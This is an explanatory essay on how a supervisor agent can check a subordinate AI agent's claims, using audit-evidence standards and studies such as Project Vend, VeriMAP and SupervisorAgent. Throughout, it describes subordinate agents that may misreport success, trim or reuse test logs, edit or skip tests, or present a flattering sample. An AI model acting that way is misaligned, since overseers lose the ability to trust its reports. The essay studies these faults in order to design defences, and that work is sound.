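For the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius, an agent that ran a real business selling from small shops in the company's offices. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, and during the first phase Anthropic's employees had talked it into selling at a loss. As chief executive, Seymour Cash set targets, received reports from Claudius in a chat channel and ruled on its financial decisions.

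After Seymour arrived as manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the business even more than discounts. The shops began to make money, but Anthropic suggests this may have happened in spite of Seymour.

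Seymour may not have caused the fall in discounts either. During the same phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models, better tools and new instructions, and employees grew tired of haggling. Because these changes overlapped, the project can't show what Seymour contributed. It does show that a supervisor can refuse many requests and still be far too lenient.

Anthropic points out that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were enthusiastic. Seymour looked up onion suppliers but did not check whether the contract was legal. It cancelled the plan only after another employee told the agents that US law has banned such contracts since 1958.

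Anthropic had more success with a simple procedure. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. Anthropic counts the procedure among its most effective changes. Claudius did these checks itself, without the manager.

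## Ways to give a supervisor independent evidence

Auditors have a similar problem to supervisor agents. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an auditor who knows much less about the business has to decide whether to accept them. Auditing rules put heavy weight on where each piece of evidence comes from.

### How auditors treat a manager's word

Many countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 500 covers evidence in general, ISA 505 covers asking outsiders to confirm facts, and ISA 580 covers written statements from management.

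*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), published by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, treats evidence as generally more reliable if it comes from an independent source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original document rather than a copy. Questioning managers and staff may reveal an error, but their answers alone do not ordinarily give enough evidence that the accounts are free of serious errors. *AS 1105*, from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company audits, ranks evidence very similarly and places a similar limit on questioning.

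Putting the answers in writing does not remove this limit. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the auditor must get a letter in which managers confirm that they have handed over all relevant information and recorded every transaction. This required letter is not sufficient evidence by itself for anything it covers. If managers don't provide it, or the auditor has serious doubts about their integrity, the auditor must decline to give an opinion on the accounts.

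PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires the auditor to check a company's bank balances by asking the bank or looking at the bank's own records. The auditor chooses which balances to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply, so the company's managers have little chance to alter either. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021), the Australian version of ISA 505, also requires the auditor to keep control of the requests.

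A request that asks a bank to fill in the amount may produce better evidence than one that asks it to confirm a stated figure, although fewer recipients may reply. A supervisor can do the same by asking a second agent how many tests pass, without mentioning that the first agent reported 40.

Auditors often receive outside documents, such as electronic bank statements, from the company's managers. For financial years starting on or after December 15, 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out how the company received and handled such files. They must also test whether the company changed the files, or test its controls over them. A test log pasted into a subordinate's report needs the same caution, because the subordinate could have shortened the test program's output or copied it from an earlier run.

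To find debts that a company may have left out of its accounts, IAASA suggests that auditors look at later payments and unpaid invoices, because checking the listed debts will not reveal the missing ones. Similarly, to find what a report omits, a supervisor has to start from the task's requirements or from a list of the files that changed. It could verify every sentence of the report and still miss the omissions.

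### Where the comparison breaks down

A supervisor agent is less independent than an outside auditor because it wrote the subordinate's brief and may have caused the error itself, as GPT-5 did when it asked about a song instead of a novel. It may also run on the same model as the subordinate.

Managers who sign a false statement risk their careers and may face prosecution. A subordinate agent faces no comparable risk, so a supervisor has less reason to give its report extra weight because the agent signed it off. But developers can run the same agent thousands of times and measure how often its reports are false, which an auditor can't do with a finance director.

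Software is also much easier to check than a company's accounts, because a supervisor can often rerun every test in minutes, while an auditor can't repeat a year of trading. The supervisor can also save a copy of the files before work begins and compare it with the finished version. However, there is often no outside party, like the bank in an audit, with a record of whether a new feature works, so the supervisor has to produce that evidence itself.

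The ranking of evidence is a professional rule of thumb, not an experimental result. IAASA warns of important exceptions, such as when an independent source doesn't know the subject. IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international standards, has proposed a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records, and its consultation closes on December 15, 2026.

### Acceptance criteria fixed before work starts

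A supervisor that decides what counts as success only after reading a report may settle for whatever the report describes. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) had the planning agent set the criteria first. In their system, VeriMAP, the planner divides a task into subtasks, specifies their inputs and outputs, and writes checks for each subtask, either as short Python programs or as instructions for a model acting as verifier.

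A subtask passes only if it meets every check. If it fails, the subordinate gets the error message or an explanation and tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner uses a record of what went wrong to write a new plan.

In the bug-fix example, the supervisor could require that the original failing test now passes, that the other 39 still pass, that no test file has changed, and that the repair is in the main copy of the project. The last condition would catch the agent that passed 225 tests but uploaded its work to the wrong place.

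Xu, Mitra and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single agent, a team without verification, and a team whose verifier had tools but no criteria beyond the subtask's instructions. GPT-4.1 planned the work in each team, and the smaller GPT-4o mini carried out the subtasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| Task set | One GPT-4.1 agent | Team without verifier | Team with general verifier | VeriMAP |
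|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad maths | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP did best on every set, but its lead over a single GPT-4.1 agent was often small. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the lead was three of the 74 problems. VeriMAP's gain over the general verifier was larger on programming and maths, where the planner could write many of its checks as code, and almost disappeared on the news questions, where most checks were in ordinary language. With o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, VeriMAP scored at least ten points lower than the general verifier on the news questions.

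The error rates on BigCodeBench-Hard help explain the difference. The general verifier wrongly accepted 71.6% of its team's solutions and wrongly rejected none. The other 28.4% were right, so it seems to have accepted everything. VeriMAP's checks wrongly accepted 23.0% and wrongly rejected 21.6%.

If those are shares of all 74 problems, VeriMAP accepted about 17 of 44 wrong solutions and rejected about 16 of 30 right ones. Only 14 of the 31 solutions it accepted were right, so a pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct. These figures understate the checks' accuracy, because wrong solutions that failed a check were retried, and the ones left at the end were the hardest to catch.

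On one olympiad problem, the criteria helped catch a mistake that the general verifier missed. The problem asked for a value of x that never solves an equation, whatever the value of another number, a. A subordinate rearranged the equation and proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the original for every a. The general verifier received only the rearranged version and accepted both answers. VeriMAP's plan passed the original equation to the final step, along with a Python check that exposed the mistake.

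These criteria are more independent than tests the subordinate writes itself, because the subordinate cannot adapt them to suit its results. They still depend on the planner's understanding of the task. For example, a planner that treats every fourth year as a leap year will require the program to accept 1900 as one.

### Tests the subordinate cannot edit

Criteria fixed in advance are of little use if the subordinate can change the tests that enforce them. The supervisor can avoid this problem by copying the tests before the work begins and running that copy on the finished code. It also needs to protect the settings that determine which tests run, since skipping a test has the same effect as deleting it.

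Sometimes a test needs to change, for example because the customer wants the program to behave differently. The subordinate can then propose the change separately, and the supervisor can compare it with the customer's request before unlocking the test.

New features need new tests, which the subordinate often has to write. The supervisor can run each new test on the old and new code. If the test passes on both, it provides no evidence that the feature works. If it fails on the old code and passes on the new, it detects a difference, but this can happen even when the subordinate has misunderstood the feature.

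Experiments with hidden tests, such as Chen and colleagues' experiment, are related evidence, but theirs did not compare agents that could edit their tests with agents that could not. Locking tests also does not improve weak ones, such as a set that never tries the year 1900.

### Read-only access to the finished work

A supervisor with read-only access, like the grading agent Gandalf, can open the changed files without accidentally repairing or damaging them. In the bug-fix example, the supervisor should open the main project itself. If the subordinate chooses which copy to send, that copy is like a bank statement that reaches an auditor through the company being audited.

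The supervisor can't tell whether the code works by reading alone. It needs to run the tests, and to do so in a disposable copy, because running a program can change files. A copy from before the work also helps it spot deleted files.

The comparison by Setia and colleagues is the most direct measure of what this access adds. The state judge caught more harms than the trajectory judge, but it also made more model calls.

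### A source for every stored fact

Agent teams often keep shared notes, and an error in the notes can mislead every agent that reads them later. A supervisor can require each entry to include the time and the file, web page or command it came from. The entry should also record whether it is a tool's output or an agent's conclusion.

Suppose a subordinate notes that the project uses version 3 of a software library. If the note gives the file name, line number and time, the supervisor can check it in one step and tell whether anyone has edited the file since. Without those details, the supervisor would have to search the project or trust the note.

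Sources also show when several notes rest on the same evidence. If three subordinates record the same release date from the same web page, the supervisor has one source, not three. Someone still has to open the source, because it may be wrong or may not support what the agent wrote.

This arrangement would address the fault in the proof-writing system *VIVA LA VIDA*, which stored reviewers' criticisms as established facts. However, that study does not show how much labeling the criticisms correctly would help.

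### Raw errors and SupervisorAgent

A subordinate may summarise "38 passed, 2 skipped" as "all tests pass". The software that runs the agents can avoid this by sending the test program's output straight to the supervisor. Long logs would fill the supervisor's working memory, so the software could send only the final lines and any error messages, and save the full log to a file that the supervisor can open if needed.

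Sending the output automatically doesn't depend on the subordinate remembering or choosing to mention a problem, unlike asking subordinates to mention their failures, which had no clear effect in *Lost in Delegation*.

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds SupervisorAgent to existing agent teams, where it reacts to errors while the team is still working. It monitors the agents' messages to each other, their tool use and their use of stored memory. To save money, a simple program without a language model decides when to call SupervisorAgent by looking for explicit errors, repetitive behaviour and very long tool outputs.

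Once called, SupervisorAgent sees the overall task, the agent's own task and its recent actions. It can let the agent continue, give it a hint, replace a tool's output with a corrected or shorter version, or start another agent to check a fact outside the team.

The main test used the 165 validation questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and reasoning. The team answered 50.9% correctly both with and without SupervisorAgent, but used 29.7% fewer tokens with it. That saving is after counting SupervisorAgent's own tokens, which averaged 15.5% of the total. The checks added less than a minute and a half per task.

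SupervisorAgent therefore made the team cheaper to run on GAIA but no more accurate. Removing its error correction lowered accuracy to 47.9%, a drop of only five questions, and removing its hints lowered it to 48.5%, a drop of only four. Accuracy rose slightly on some of the other test sets and fell slightly on others.

A false report of "fixed, all tests pass" would probably never reach SupervisorAgent. The report is short, contains no error message and need not follow repetitive behaviour, so none of the three triggers applies. The design is better suited to catching errors and repetitive behaviour than false claims of success.

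Shortening long outputs contributed more to the saving than SupervisorAgent's other actions, and without it the saving fell from 29.7% to 16.0%. But shortening can remove evidence. Lin and colleagues found that apparent clutter, such as a web page's formatting code or a sign that the text had been cut off, was useful to agents, and that removing too much of it could harm performance. A supervisor that shortens an output should keep the original so another agent can check what is missing.

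### How many claims to check

A supervisor may not be able to afford to check every claim in a long report. If a fraction f of the claims is false and it checks n of them at random, then

probability of finding at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of claims that are false | 5 checks | 10 checks | 22 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 230 |
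| 5% | 23% | 40% | 68% | 45 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 25% | 76% | 94% | 99.8% | 9 |

So a few checks are enough to expose a careless subordinate, but not to find a rare mistake. The formula assumes a long list of claims. In a report with only 20 claims, two of them false, ten checks would have a 76% chance of finding at least one false claim, because the supervisor would not check the same claim twice.

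It also assumes that every check works. If checks catch only half of the false claims they're applied to, a 10% error rate is as hard to detect as a 5% rate with perfect checks, and the supervisor needs 45 checks instead of 22. Finding one false claim doesn't locate the others, so the supervisor should check the rest of the report or send it back.

The supervisor has to choose the claims itself, after the subordinate has finished. If the subordinate chooses them, or knows which ones to expect, the sample may look better than the rest. A supervisor could check every high-stakes claim, such as whether a payment went through, and a random sample of the others. Auditors also pick out large or suspicious items, but the PCAOB does not let them treat results from those items as representative of everything else.

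### When a check is worth its cost

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a person who hands a task to an AI system and decides how much effort to spend on checking the result. They did not study supervisor agents, but the calculation carries over. Their "verification surplus" is the expected gain from checking minus its cost:

surplus = (1 − p) × [(b + l) × q − c] × D − v

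Here p is the chance that the delegated work is right, b is the benefit of right work, and l is the loss from wrong work. The check costs v and detects an error with probability D. If it finds an error, redoing the task costs c and succeeds with probability q.

Suppose a subordinate's repairs are right 80% of the time. A good repair is worth $10, a bad one costs $20, and redoing the work costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time. Redoing a bad repair then gains 30 × 0.9 − 2, or $25, on average. A test that catches 80% of bad repairs gains 0.2 × 0.8 × 25, or $4 per task, so it is worth running if it costs less than that. If the repairs were right 99% of the time, the same test would gain only 20 cents per task.

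The formula leaves out false alarms. In this example, each one costs $5, made up of $2 for the unnecessary work and $3 for the 10% chance of turning a $10 benefit into a $20 loss. If the test rejects 5% of good repairs, false alarms cost about 20 cents per task when the subordinate is right 80% of the time, and about 25 cents when it is right 99% of the time. At 99%, the check loses money even if it is free to run. The supervisor would do better to investigate a failed test before ordering new work.

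In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, whoever decides how much to check may not bear all the consequences of a mistake. In their illustrative case, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, so a rational worker may check less than the institution would like. They also show that a small change in ability can cause a sudden switch, for example from checking delegated work to accepting it unchecked. A developer could create the same incentive to check too little by rewarding a supervisor for finishing quickly without penalising it for accepting bad work.

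A supervisor can decide how to verify a task before delegating it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose that an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If no one can, the agent should split the task until each part can be verified with an available method, such as a test or a formal proof. They suggest skipping these procedures for short, low-risk and predictable tasks, because the overhead may exceed the value of the work.

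This is a design proposal, and splitting a task can create mismatches between the parts. For example, two functions may each pass their tests even though one returns a distance in metres and the other expects feet, so the supervisor still needs a check on the combined result.

### When another organisation runs the subordinate

Locked tests and read-only access are easiest to arrange when one organisation runs the whole team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations follow agreed rules; and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. The controls an organisation can apply on its own weaken with each tier.

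A supervisor that hires another company's agent to fix a bug may have no right to see the agent's trajectory, but it can still run its own tests on the code it receives. If the agent did the work on the other company's computers, the two companies would have to agree beforehand on access to the results.

If a company won't let its auditors contact a third party, they ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid, reconsider the risk of fraud, and seek other reliable evidence, according to ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit*. A supervisor could respond in the same way to a refusal to share a test log, because the claim remains unchecked even if there is a good reason for the refusal, such as customer privacy.

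### When there is nothing to check against

Some claims have no independent evidence yet. If a subordinate predicts that a software library will drop support for an old version within six months, the supervisor cannot look up the answer. It can check the facts behind the forecast, such as the library's release history, and review how often the subordinate's earlier forecasts came true. Similarly, when managers state their intentions, auditors check whether the managers carried out earlier ones and are able to carry out the current ones. The supervisor can also save the forecast with its date and compare it with the outcome later.

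Matters of taste may never have an independent answer. A supervisor can check that a logo has the right dimensions and spells the company's name correctly, but only the customer can decide whether they find it appealing, and approval from more agents would not replace the customer's opinion. For such tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend bringing in people and revising the work in response to their comments.

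If the claim matters and the supervisor cannot check it, the supervisor has three reasonable options:

- It can abstain, which means giving no verdict, much as an auditor declines to give an opinion. This suits a question that nobody needs answered immediately.
- It can escalate the decision to a person who has the missing knowledge or the authority to accept the risk. This is especially important before an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending an email to customers.
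- It can pass the claim on but mark it as unverified, which suits work that can continue safely even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

Escalation takes people's time, and a person who receives only the subordinate's report is in no better position than the supervisor. The request should therefore include the evidence so far and state what is missing. Other agents that copy or summarise an unverified claim must keep the "unverified" label. If the supervisor in the bug-fix example cannot run the tests, it should tell the user that the subordinate reported fixing the bug but that nobody has confirmed it.
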